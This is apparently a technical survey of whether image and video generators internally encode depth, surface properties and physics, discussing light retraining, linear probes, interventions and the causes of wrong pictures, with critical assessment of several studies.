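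### Depth maps from a bedroom generator

A generator may contain information that no ordinary prompt brings out. One example is depth, the distance from the camera to each point in a scene. A photograph of a bedroom depends on these distances but doesn't show them directly.

Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, found a way to get depth maps from a generator without retraining it. StyleGAN is an older type of generator that turns a list of numbers $w$, called a latent code, into a picture $G(w)$ in a single pass. The version they used had learned from photographs of bedrooms. They looked for one fixed list of numbers $d$ that they could add to any code to get a depth map of the same room:

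$$G(w)=\text{picture of a room},\qquad G(w+d)=\text{depth map of that room}$$

They found such a list for depth, and others for surface normals (the directions in which surfaces face), albedo (the colour of a surface apart from the light falling on it) and shading (the effect of that light). Each search used about 2,000 generated images of rooms, though 200 were often enough, and took less than two minutes.

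The same $d$ works for every room, so it can't contain information about where the bed is in any particular room. That information must come from the code and the generator's weights, which the search didn't change. This is the best evidence in this area that a generator had the information before the search.

The search did need examples of correct depth maps, which came from ZoeDepth, a network trained to estimate depth. StyleGAN's depth maps were closer to ZoeDepth's than four other estimators' were, but this result is less impressive because only StyleGAN's had been chosen to resemble ZoeDepth's.

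Two other results are harder to explain by imitation. Changing the lighting in a room shouldn't change the maps of its surfaces. When Bhattad and colleagues relit a generated room, StyleGAN's maps changed less than those of the specialised networks. Multiplying albedo by shading should also reproduce the original picture. Although the team had searched for the two separately, StyleGAN's albedo and shading reproduced the picture more accurately than those of the network that had guided the search.

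They also tested whether adding a fixed list of numbers could make StyleGAN produce any change to a picture. They searched for a list that would swap the left and right halves and didn't find one. A swap is simple to describe but has nothing to do with the properties of a scene, so the failure suggests that depth is special in some way. But this is only one comparison, and moving half a room may be harder for StyleGAN than recolouring it.

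### Small adapters

Other types of generator don't have such a convenient latent code. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, therefore retrained several generators very lightly, including Stable Diffusion. They left the original weights alone and trained a small addition called an adapter. If a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix of weights $W$, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

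$$o = Wa + W_uW_l\,a$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, the size Du and colleagues usually chose, would contain only 16,000.

These adapters increased Stable Diffusion's weight count by 0.17%, and smaller ones that added 0.04% still worked fairly well. With an adapter, the model took a real photograph and produced a map of its surface normals, depth, albedo or shading. The team trained the normals adapter on 4,000 photographs. Its predicted normals were off by 20.3 degrees on average, compared with 18.9 for Omnidata-v2, a specialised network trained on more than 12 million labelled examples.

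Du and colleagues also ran the most important control, training the same kind of adapter on a copy of Stable Diffusion's network with random weights. That adapter failed to recover the normals, so the original must have relied on something the network learned from captioned images. Later versions of Stable Diffusion, which make better pictures, also gave better normals.

Information about surfaces apparently emerges from several kinds of training on images, not only from training to generate them. DINOv2, which learned from images without generating any, had an average error of 19.7 degrees with a small adapter, about the same as Stable Diffusion's. The team also acknowledges that its experiments don't show whether a generator uses this information when it makes a picture.

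### Vision Banana

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues at Google (2026) lightly retrained Nano Banana Pro, one of the best image generators of its time. They continued training it on its original data mixed with a small share of examples of visual tasks, and called the result Vision Banana. Its output for every task is a picture in an agreed code. When prompted to find the skateboards in a photograph, for example, it colours them pure yellow, and a simple program then reads off the yellow area.

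For depth, the code is a scale of colours that runs from black to white by way of several others. With the settings the team chose, a point at a distance of $d$ metres gets the colour at position

$$f(d)=1-\left(1+\frac{d}{10}\right)^{-2}$$

on the scale. A wall one metre away is at 0.17, one at ten metres is at 0.75, and one at 100 metres is at 0.99. Nearby distances therefore get most of the colours. Reversing the formula turns the colours in Vision Banana's picture back into metres.

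The table compares it with Depth Anything 3, a leading specialised model, on the four photo collections that both were tested on. Each score is the share of points where the estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

| Test photographs | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NYU | 0.948 | 0.963 |
| ETH3D | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| DIODE, indoor | 0.917 | 0.838 |
| KITTI | 0.915 | 0.953 |
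| **Average** | **0.929** | **0.918** |

Without the indoor photographs from DIODE, Vision Banana would lose its narrow lead, and Depth Anything 3 would be ahead by 0.944 to 0.933. On a further set of driving scenes, Vision Banana scored 0.643, well below the 0.840 of UniK3D, another specialised model. Still, it is remarkable that a picture generator came so close to Depth Anything 3, especially since only Depth Anything 3 receives technical details of the camera.

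Vision Banana also did well at dividing street scenes into categories such as road, person and sky. On the Cityscapes benchmark it scored 69.9, compared with 65.2 for SAM 3, a specialised model from Meta. Neither had trained on Cityscapes, and a model that had done so scored 84.2.

In two other tests, Vision Banana had help from a language model. Prompts in SA-Co/Gold often name objects that aren't in the picture, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first decided whether there was anything to find. In ReasonSeg, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned indirect questions into plain descriptions of the object. SAM 3 had the same help in ReasonSeg, so that comparison is fair, but Vision Banana's scores on the two tests don't measure what it can do alone. The depth and Cityscapes results don't have this problem.

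### Whether the retraining taught the skill

Gabeur and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary internal representations, which "only needed to be unlocked". Alternatively, the retraining may have taught it the skill. Some of what Vision Banana can do must be new, since Nano Banana Pro had presumably never encountered this exact colour scale for depth. The disagreement is about whether the retraining taught only the scale or also how to judge distance.

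The strongest argument that retraining unlocks existing knowledge is that all the depth examples in the retraining came from computer-rendered scenes, yet Vision Banana works on real photographs. Its knowledge of photographs probably came from its earlier training. There is also evidence that generators can do some of these tasks without retraining. Wiedemer and colleagues asked Nano Banana, an earlier Google model, to colour in the separate objects in photographs, and it scored 0.73, almost the same as Veo 3.

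Another of the team's arguments, that Vision Banana still makes pictures about as well as Nano Banana Pro, is weaker. People preferred Vision Banana's pictures 53.5% of the time and its edits 47.8% of the time, which shows that the retraining did little damage. The retraining could still have added a lot, because a large network can learn a new skill without losing an old one, particularly if it keeps training on the original data.

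The amount of retraining is also unclear. The team says that it mixed in the new examples "at a very low ratio", but a low ratio can still mean a lot of data. In a training run of a billion images, for example, 1% would be ten million new examples. Even the 250 labelled pictures that Du and colleagues used in their smallest experiments would provide about 65 million labelled points at 512 by 512 pixels, although neighbouring points mostly repeat one another.

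Du and colleagues' adapter also improved with more examples, its average error on surface normals falling from 27.7 degrees with 250 pictures to 20.3 with 4,000. A linear probe, which reads information from the activations without changing them, stayed between 28 and 29 degrees even with 16,000 pictures. The team argues that the information is spread over many layers, so a probe on one layer misses most of it. But the adapter may also have learned to calculate something that the network had never calculated.

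Comparing the generator with an untrained network given the same examples can show that the generator's earlier training helped, but not that it could already estimate distance. Spanish speakers learn Portuguese faster than other people do, without already knowing it. A generator may likewise have learned about edges, objects and their usual sizes without ever combining them into an estimate of distance. Gabeur and colleagues compare Vision Banana with specialised models and with Nano Banana Pro, and neither comparison shows how much an untrained network would have learned from the same examples.

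Even if Nano Banana Pro could already judge distance, it might not have learned this from drawing ordinary photographs. The web contains many depth maps and coloured diagrams of objects, often next to the original photographs in research papers and tutorials. If these were in its training data, which Google hasn't published, the model could have learned the tasks directly. This is less of a concern for StyleGAN, which was trained only on photographs of bedrooms.

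The experiment with invented badges avoided much of this difficulty because its extra training gave no clue to the shapes of the badges in the test. With depth, however, a rule learned from some rooms also applies to others. Light retraining is therefore much better at showing that a generator has learned a particular fact than that it has learned a general skill.

A useful experiment for general skills would retrain a generator on two tasks, with the same number of examples for each. In the first, it would draw the depth of each point. In the second, it would draw something equally complicated that ordinary pictures give a generator no reason to learn, such as the depth at each place in the picture if the left and right halves of the room were swapped. If the generator learned true depth from far fewer examples, and an untrained network of the same design showed no such difference, the skill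 probably would not have come from the retraining.

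## Probing the activations of image and video generators

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that predicts some property of the scene from the generator's activations. Unlike retraining, probing leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Probes can reveal when the layout of a picture is determined and where in the network that information is located, which the finished picture doesn't show. But a probe can also make accurate predictions from the activations of a network that has learned nothing.

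### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a generator's activations contain the distance from the camera to each part of a bathroom. They would proceed like this:

1. Generate many pictures of rooms. At one layer of the network and one denoising step, record the list of activations $a$ for each small patch of each picture.
2. Label every patch with its distance.
3. On some of the pictures, find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that bring the prediction $\hat d = w\cdot a + b$ as close as possible to the labels.
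4. Keep $w$ and $b$ fixed, and measure the error on the remaining pictures.

If a patch had only three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the weights were 0.6, −0.4 and 1.0 with $b=0$, the probe would predict 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.1 metres. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations per patch. The same weights apply to every patch of every picture, so they can't store where the bathtub stands in a particular room.

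This probe is linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds. A more powerful probe, like an adapter, might learn to compute the distance itself, so its success would be weak evidence that the generator had done so. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some researchers want the simplest possible probe for this reason, while others want the most powerful one available because a weak probe underestimates how much information the activations contain. Simple probes are better for testing whether a generator has an internal variable for distance, since that would mean the network has already computed it.

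### Why a high score is not enough

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. Training a probe on each of 16 layers at each of 15 denoising steps means running 240 tests. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 12 of them will look significant by chance.

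Probes also often work on networks with random weights, a problem that correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve. Random weights scramble the input but keep most of its information, and with enough activations a weighted sum can often recover what the probe needs. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to design molecules and could read how drug-like a molecule was with a score of 0.586. The same network with random weights gave 0.581, and no other property differed by more than 0.036. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had taught it something that the probes didn't detect.

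An untrained network of the same design is therefore an important baseline. Researchers also probe the network's own input to check that the network has made the property easier to read, and they shuffle the labels to check that the probe can't fit arbitrary ones.

A probe that beats all these baselines still shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers intervene by altering the activations until the probe reads a different value. They then let the generator finish the picture and check whether the picture has changed to match. If the network uses the information, changing "light from the left" to "light from the right" should move the bathtub's shadow to the other side.

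### Depth in Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues followed this whole procedure in their 2023 study of Stable Diffusion, which was trained without depth data. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each. They then removed offensive and distorted pictures, pictures without depth such as comic art, and pictures with no clear foreground object, which left 617. They trained the probes on 246 of these and tested them on the other 371.

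One probe had to separate the main object from the background. The team measured the overlap between the predicted area $A$ and the labelled area $B$ with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap:

$$D=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

At the last denoising step, the probes scored 0.85 on average, while the best score from a copy of the network with random weights was 0.30. For depth, the average relative error was 0.47, compared with 0.95 at best for the random network. Both gaps are far larger than in the molecule study, so training must have put most of this information into an easily readable form.

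A generated room has no true depth to measure, so Chen and colleagues got their labels by running two other networks on the finished pictures: TRACER, which outlines the most eye-catching object, and MiDaS, which estimates depth. The depth probe therefore learned to predict MiDaS's estimates, and it would score higher for repeating MiDaS's errors, such as treating a mirror as a doorway. The result shows that Stable Diffusion's activations contain something close to a good depth estimator's output for the picture, which is a slightly weaker finding than that they contain consistent geometry.

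More surprisingly, the probe could outline the main object at step 2 of 15, and by step 5 it could recover the layout of a hotel room while the picture still looked like noise to a person. MiDaS got nothing useful from the same unfinished picture until step 11. The comparison put MiDaS at some disadvantage, because it had to work from the noisy picture. The network also predicts the clean picture at every step, and a blurry version of the room might already have been visible in that prediction.

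Chen and colleagues also probed Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the separate network that compresses and restores images, to check whether depth was already present in the compressed images. At step 5, the autoencoder's overlap for the main object was only 0.15, compared with 0.84 for the denoising network. By the last step it had reached 0.71, so finding the object in a finished picture takes little extra computation, but the autoencoder's depth error was still 0.84. Depth is therefore better evidence than the object's location that the denoising network computes something about the scene.

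Within the denoising network, the depth information was stronger in the attention layers than in the convolutional layers. This fits the idea that depth depends on relations between distant parts of a scene, which small patches alone would not capture.

### Moving an object by changing activations

For the interventions, Chen and colleagues applied five random shifts to the outline of the main object in each test picture, each moving it 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They then restarted the generator with the same prompt and starting noise. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, then let the generator finish normally.

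In the new pictures, the object's outline overlapped the target by 0.69 (the median of 1,855 attempts), compared with 0.46 in the original pictures. The original pictures' overlap is high because large objects still overlap their old position after a small shift. A 300-by-300-pixel object moved 100 pixels both horizontally and vertically would overlap its old position by 0.44. Shifting the depth map in the same way gave an error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures.

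Merely damaging the activations would be unlikely to move an object to a spot that the researchers had picked at random, so this is good evidence that the generator uses the information to place things. It is less clear that the depth variable stands for distance specifically, because shifting a whole depth map also shifts the floor, the walls and everything else that goes with depth. A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues addresses this better. They inserted a copy of an object's depth map into the activations, and a second object appeared in the picture. When they increased its distance, it looked farther away, in some cases smaller or more blurred. But they had to edit each depth map by hand, so they report only a few examples.

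The interventions also show when the layout becomes fixed. Changing the activations late in denoising had little effect on the object's position, although the probe predicted it most accurately at that stage. By then the position was already set in the partly denoised picture, and the activations mostly reflected it.

### Speed and gravity in video generators

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of borrowed labels by using a physics simulator, which supplied the exact speed, direction, momentum and strength of gravity. The team rendered 200 short videos of each of three scenes: a ball rolling on a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball flying through the air. They added noise to the videos, gave each one to a video generator with a clean first frame, and recorded the activations from a single denoising step.

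They scored the probes with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value for video $i$, $\hat y_i$ the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. With shuffled labels, the probes averaged −0.056. The table shows scores at a medium noise level, with the activations first and the generator's own input second.

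| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.78 |
| Its direction (one of two components) | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Total momentum of two colliding balls | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Gravity acting on a flying ball | 0.92 / 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.30 |

The scores for speed and direction are high but not very informative at this noise level, because the probe could read most of the same information from the input. Gravity is a much more informative test because it appears only in how the ball's speed changes, which no single frame shows. The simulated gravity also varied from video to video and was only about a fiftieth of the Earth's, so a generator couldn't do well by using the Earth's value.

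At the highest noise level, a linear probe could read nothing from the input but could already read speed and direction accurately from the activations of Wan and CogVideoX. The motion of a particular simulated ball can't have originated in the networks. If the information came from the videos, the networks must have extracted it from traces too faint or too scattered for the probe to detect.

The probes got these scores with help from the simulator, which supplied the ball's true position so that the team could average the activations in a small disk around it. If activations carry any information about their location in the frame, sampling them along the ball's path could reveal the path. To test this, Kneifl and colleagues also probed a disk that followed a mirror image of the path on the other side of the frame. Those activations still carried some information about direction, but considerably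 less than the ones around the ball. The study didn't probe an untrained network with the same disk, which would have been a more complete check.

Averaging over the whole frame removes this help, and the scores for gravity then fall to between 0.13 and 0.23. The information could still be present, because the ball covers only 1–2% of the frame and the background easily outweighs it in the average. The drop means that the networks store information about the motion mostly at the ball, although they need several frames to compute it.

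Information also spreads across time. In the collisions, the activations for frames before the impact contained a good deal of information about the speed after it. That information could have come from the later frames rather than from a prediction, because these generators process all the frames of a clip together.

### New scenes and a ball that changes direction

A probe might depend on the look of the scenes it trained on. Kneifl and colleagues therefore trained probes on one scene and tested them on another that had a different floor, a can in place of the ball, a different camera position or five balls instead of two. Without adjustment, the probes did badly, with a median score of 0.16, but their predictions still rose and fell with the true values (median correlation 0.90). After the team used ten videos from the new scene to correct the predictions' scale and zero point, the median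 score was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora.

Open-Sora's probes had done fairly well in the original scenes, so a high score in one scene is weak evidence that a generator has a general variable for motion. Even for the other two generators, the scale had to be corrected, which suggests that the order of speeds, from slow to fast, carries over more than a fixed code for each speed.

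The team also tried to change the motion. They took 52 starting noise patterns from which each generator made a ball roll left, and pushed the activations towards "right" during the first quarter of the denoising. The ball then rolled right in 45% of Wan's videos, 35% of CogVideoX's and 31% of Open-Sora's. Using the prompt to ask for a ball that rolls right worked less well, at 30%, 2% and 4% respectively.

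Pushing towards "left" instead never made a ball roll right, so the reversals weren't just the result of disturbing the network. But the pushes did cause some damage. All of Open-Sora's videos clearly showed a ball rolling left before a push to the left, and only 33% still did afterwards.

Kneifl and colleagues could steer only direction. A linear probe reads gravity poorly from both the noisy input and the clean video that the network is trying to recover, which suggests that the network's representation of gravity is learned and emergent, in the terms that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use for world models. But nobody has shown that this representation affects the motion. The representation of direction does affect the motion, but a probe can also read direction from the clean video, so the task itself may have forced the network to represent it.

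Kneifl and colleagues also point out that their probes read physical states and not the laws that connect them. A generator could encode a ball's speed at every moment and still show the ball speeding up for no reason, which would fit the mistakes Kang and colleagues' models made.

### Signs of implausible physics

Probes do much worse on ordinary generated videos. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) used about 4,500 videos that people had rated for physical common sense. The videos came from several generators. They passed them through CogVideoX-2B, a small open video generator, and trained linear probes to tell plausible videos from implausible ones.

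The best probe ranked a plausible video above an implausible one in 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 54% for a probe on the noisy input. The network therefore adds some signal, but the signal is weak. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge using the same kind of measure.

It may also have little to do with physics. The activations differed strongly depending on which generator had made the video, and some generators make more plausible videos than others. Tang and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe on each generator's videos, and these probes ranked between 53% and 71% of pairs correctly. When they tested the probes on videos from a different generator, the average fell to 54%. A probe that detected a general sign of broken physics should have carried over better, so these probes seem mostly to have learned how each generator's videos go wrong.

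Tang and colleagues then trained a slightly more complex classifier for each of three generators and compared it with the method from *LikePhys*, which uses the denoising error. The classifiers ranked 66% to 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 49% to 63% for the denoising error. Activations may therefore contain information about plausibility that the denoising error does not reflect. But the classifiers were trained on people's ratings, which may explain part of their advantage.

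The team also used the classifiers to make better videos, by starting four at once and dropping the least plausible ones along the way. With CogVideoX-2B, this method scored 0.515 on a test of physical realism, compared with 0.490 for dropping videos at random. The paper cites a score of 0.370 for the ordinary generator and attributes much of the rise from there to starting four videos. That can't be right, because a video picked at random from four is no better on average than a single video. The 0.370 came from an earlier paper, so a difference in set-up more likely explains that part of the rise, and the classifiers' contribution is about 0.025.

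Adjusting the half-finished video to raise the classifier's score had a bigger effect on CogVideoX-5B, whose score rose from 0.363 to 0.496, but brought no further benefit for Wan 2.1. The gain for CogVideoX-5B doesn't show that the generator itself uses the signal, because the adjustment changed the video the network was working on, and any outside judge of physics could in principle guide a generator the same way.

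### Two encodings of the same picture

Unified multimodal models often turn a picture into numbers in two ways, one for answering questions about it and one for generating or editing it. *What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in six models, using 2,084 pairs of pictures that differ only in an object, an attribute such as colour, a count or a spatial relation.

Any change to a picture alters its encoding somewhat. For each pair, the team therefore made a control picture by changing the same region by the same amount without changing its meaning, for example by adjusting the contrast. If $\rho$ is the largest local change in the encoding, the sensitivity to meaning is

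$$C=\log\frac{\rho(\text{original},\ \text{edited})}{\rho(\text{original},\ \text{control})}$$

The generation side was more sensitive in all six models and for all four kinds of change. The team counted a response as strong if the edit changed the encoding more than twice as much as the control did. On average, 28% of the edits produced a strong response in the generation side alone, and 2.5% in the understanding side alone. The generation side's advantage was smallest for changes in count. It shrank in every case when the team scrambled the blocks of the picture, so it depends partly on a normal spatial layout.

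Despite the paper's title, these results show little about what a generator has learned. For four of the six models, the "generation side" was the output of the image compressor, recorded before the generator processed it. Such compressors learn to restore the picture, so they have to keep its details. The encoders for answering questions are mostly similar to CLIP, so they can discard whatever captions leave out. A large change in the encoding also doesn't mean that a probe could recover what changed.

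The extra detail is useful, though. When Ru and colleagues gave the language side of BAGEL access to the generation-side encoding, its average score on five tests of visual detail was 59.6%, compared with 53.6% after ordinary training on the same questions. The team had also added components and first trained them on a million images, so the encoding may not account for all of the gain. Lack of access to this encoding may help explain why unified models miss details in pictures they are shown. It doesn't explain why SenseNova-U1 couldn't state jersey numbers, because in that test the model had to recall the number without seeing a picture.

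### Information the network does not use

Probe scores show where in a network information is easy to read, which may not be where the network uses it. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that the layers where they could most easily read physical plausibility were not the layers that most affected the video when disturbed.

Interventions are better evidence, but they can produce both false negatives and false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that large networks often have several routes to the same result. Suppose a generator tracks the light in a bathroom with two variables, either of which is enough to place the shadow. Changing one might have no effect, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the generator doesn't use it. An intervention can also produce the expected picture through a route the network doesn't normally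 use.

Testing several consequences of one change reduces the second risk. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for a representation of lighting next. In the bathtub scene, changing a variable for the direction of the light should move the shadow, the highlight on the tub and the bright patch on the floor together, while the taps and tiles stay where they are. The same change should also work in rooms unlike those the probe was trained on. If only the shadow moved, the researchers would have found a way to move shadows, but not a variable for the direction of the light.

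## What a wrong picture shows

A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so a generator may draw something wrong even though it has learned what is right. Suppose someone asks for the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo and gets a polished drawing of some other creature. There are at least five possible explanations:

- The generator never learned what the mascot looks like.
- It did learn this, but the prompt doesn't call it up, perhaps because most captions used the mascot's name, Myaku-Myaku, and the prompt doesn't.
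- The prompt calls it up, but the generator draws it badly.
- The random starting noise leads the picture astray early on, and later steps don't correct it.
- Tuning after the main training, for instance to make pictures people like, pushes the drawing towards a more conventional character.

When a generator draws a mascot wrong, it may never have learned what the mascot looks like, but the picture could look much the same if the error had another cause. The picture also won't show any sign of doubt, because the generator produces an image even when the subject was missing from its training data.

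### Prompts about rare things

In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for blaming wrong pictures on missing knowledge. They studied about 20,000 requests to a commercial image service and built a benchmark, SearchGen-Bench, around the kinds of request that generators get wrong. Its 751 prompts include requests for a particular video-game character, the flag of Bhutan with the correct dragon, and Spartan soldiers in historically accurate armour.

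A judge model scored each picture from 0 to 100 on up to nine components. Some of these, such as a checklist that covers whether a celebrity is recognisable, depend on the generator's knowledge. Others measure how well it renders a picture, including sharpness and the anatomy of figures.

The team divided the prompts into 100 that generators handle well unaided and 651 that require outside knowledge. Four open generators averaged between 21 and 28 points on the 651. The table shows some of the component scores, with the 100 easier prompts first.

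| Generator | Checklist | Image quality | Physical plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 52 / 18 | 58 / 31 | 60 / 37 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 64 / 24 | 64 / 37 | 67 / 49 |
| Qwen-Image | 75 / 25 | 68 / 40 | 74 / 45 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 79 / 71 | 69 / 75 | 74 / 77 |

The open generators' rendering scores fell a long way, though less than their knowledge scores. Wang and colleagues write that the rendering scores hold steady while the knowledge scores collapse, but FLUX.2 Klein 9B lost 42% of its score for image quality and 27% for physical plausibility, compared with 62% of its checklist score. Not knowing what a flag looks like shouldn't make a picture less sharp. Either the 651 prompts are also harder to draw, as labelled diagrams and period lettering would be, or the judge marked wrong pictures down on every measure.

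The team's choice of prompts also widens the gap. They picked the 100 easier prompts because generators did well on them, which partly guaranteed high scores on that set. Those prompts could be easy for any reason, including being easy to draw.

Giving the generator the missing knowledge is a more direct test. In one experiment, a language model searched the web for everything a prompt seemed to require and passed the results to the generator. On prompts that call for visual references, Qwen-Image's score rose from 32.8 to 39.7, which closes only a fifth of the gap to the 67.4 it scored on the easier prompts. A more selective method reached 44.4, but it made one picture with search and one without, then kept the better one. That raised scores by almost eight points even on prompts that needed no search.

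The small gain leaves it unclear how much of the low scores is due to missing knowledge. The generators may still have lacked the knowledge, since some searches returned poor references and the generators often copied irrelevant parts of them. Similarly, most pictures in *KnowVis* still failed after the prompts spelled out the relevant facts.

The rarity of the subjects is the best reason to think that much of the knowledge is missing. Of the 31,537 people, characters and other things that the team collected from users' requests, 93% appeared in only one request. Many of them are probably rare in training sets too, so it was already likely that a generator hadn't learned them. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, whose overall score barely changed between the two sets of prompts, may have learned more or looked things up. Wang and colleagues credit live search, but note that the companies' public documentation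 doesn't say whether their systems search.

A generator can't have learned what something looks like if it first appeared after the training data was collected, and we don't need a picture to establish that. The Expo mascot is a less clear case, because the organisers chose its design in 2022 and a generator trained in 2025 could have seen many photographs of it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat it as too recent for generators to have seen.

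### A concept that prompts couldn't reach

A generator can also fail when it has learned everything it needs. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a small diffusion model on tiny pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, using numbers for colour and size as prompts. They then asked it for a small blue circle, which it had never seen.

With ordinary prompts, some of five training runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, and the others never did. The team then tried two other ways to get the circle from the partly trained models. They either exaggerated the prompt, asking for a stronger blue than any in the training pictures, or changed the model's internal representation of the prompt by adding the component that stands for blue. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps onwards.

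Both methods pushed the model towards blue, but this worked only from about 6,000 steps. The model must have learned something by then that let it change the colour without changing the size, so the push alone does not explain the result. The team also inserted the prompt-processing part of a fully trained model into earlier versions of the same model. This worked from about the same point in training, which suggests that the model spent the remaining steps mainly learning to connect prompts to an ability it already had.

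The delay can be much longer with photographs. Park and colleagues trained a model on celebrity portraits that included no women with hats. Even after two million training steps, the model left out the hat when prompted for a woman with a hat. Changing its internal representation could already produce the hat after about 500,000 steps.

Incomplete captions can cause this kind of failure. In another experiment, the team trained the model on red triangles, red circles and blue circles, but left the colour out of some of the prompts for red triangles. As they left it out more often, the model's output for "blue triangle" went from blue to purple to red. When half of those prompts lacked the colour, ordinary prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated prompts worked in all five after about 1,000. People who caption photographs of strawberries rarely mention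 that they are red, and Park and colleagues show a large generator drawing a red strawberry when the prompt asks for a yellow one.

*LGTM* (2026) reports that when a prompt specified light from the left or the right, an ordinary diffusion model drew shadows that matched the prompt only about 52% of the time. Changing the starting noise, with no further training, made it much more accurate. The model could evidently draw a scene lit from either side, but the prompt had little influence on which side the light came from.

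These results carry over only partly to the mascot. The small model was trained on images of blue things and small things and only had to combine them. No change to a prompt can bring out a design that was never in the training images. But a generator might have been trained on hundreds of photographs of the mascot with captions like "a great day at the Expo". It could then have learned the design without connecting it to the words in the prompt, much as the portrait model had learned hats but couldn't be prompted to put them on women.

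### Physics that goes wrong on the way to the video

Video generators often break the laws of physics, and two studies from 2026 suggest that the cause isn't always ignorance. Esmati and colleagues tested whether a generator's activations distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. They ran the generator backwards on existing videos, from clean video to noise, and trained linear probes on its activations along the way.

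Across two benchmarks, the probes for the generator WAN-1.3B classified 81% of videos correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the compressed video that the generator takes as its input did no better than guessing, so the network must have computed something that made the two kinds of video easier to tell apart. Probes on V-JEPA 2, a network that learns by predicting missing parts of videos, were right on 71%. On a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, the scores for all the models were between about 55% and 68%.

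The paper's subtitle says that these generators "know more than they show", and the text adds that their videos break the same laws that the probes detect. But Esmati and colleagues rely on other studies for this and didn't measure how often the three generators' own videos break those laws. A direct comparison would have WAN-1.3B generate many videos of objects passing behind screens and count how often the objects vanish. Spotting that an object has vanished may also be easier than keeping track of it while making a video.

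This probing method can't easily show whether a generator has learned what a mascot looks like. A probe for impossible events can be trained on some videos and tested on others, because the distinction between possible and impossible events applies to all of them. But a probe trained on correct and incorrect pictures of one mascot would learn the right design from the labels, whether or not the generator had learned it.

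In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a video goes wrong. They asked Wan2.1-1.3B for a video of a basketball falling onto a wooden floor and bouncing. With one random starting pattern the ball bounced normally, but with three others it bounced in mid-air, floated or froze.

The ball's path took shape in about the first five of 50 denoising steps. At first, each frame had several candidate positions for the ball, and the network's attention layers settled on one by comparing frames. These layers use a position code that makes each patch of a frame attend mostly to the same place in other frames. So a position that settled early in one frame pulled the ball towards the same spot in neighbouring frames, even where a falling ball should have moved on.

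In one failed video, a plausible low position was the leading candidate for the ball in one frame at step 2. By step 3, a higher position had replaced it because the ball's position in another frame had already settled close to that higher one. In the finished video, the ball hung in the air.

To test this account, the team weakened the position code's preference for nearby places during the first five steps. The generator's score for physical common sense on VideoPhy, a benchmark of 343 prompts, rose from 29% to 40% without retraining. The change was only a scaling factor and contained no information about gravity, so at least some of the original failures must have come from how the network planned the motion, not from a lack of knowledge about how things move. The team had to search for a scaling factor that worked, so the improvement may be slightly overstated.

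Having a language model rewrite the prompts raised the score to 44%, and combining both changes with light retraining raised it to 63%. These gains are harder to interpret, because a rewritten prompt can describe the correct motion and the retraining used videos chosen to illustrate physical laws. With the scaling factor alone, 60% of the videos still failed, and the generator may well lack the knowledge for many of those.

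### Shadows and perspective since 2023

General claims about what image generators get wrong can quickly go out of date, as shadows and perspective show. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023), Sarkar, Mai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell generated pictures from real photographs without access to the pixels. One classifier received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines in the picture, and a third a map of its perspective. The researchers tested them mainly on pictures from generators such as Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky 3, including many that a classifier with access to the pixels had mistaken for real photographs.

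The classifiers correctly ranked a real and a generated picture in 72% to 97% of pairs. They might have done so because generated rooms contain fewer lines or simpler furniture, not because the geometry was wrong. But maps of what influenced the classifiers often pointed to actual errors, such as two chairs whose shadows implied different light sources.

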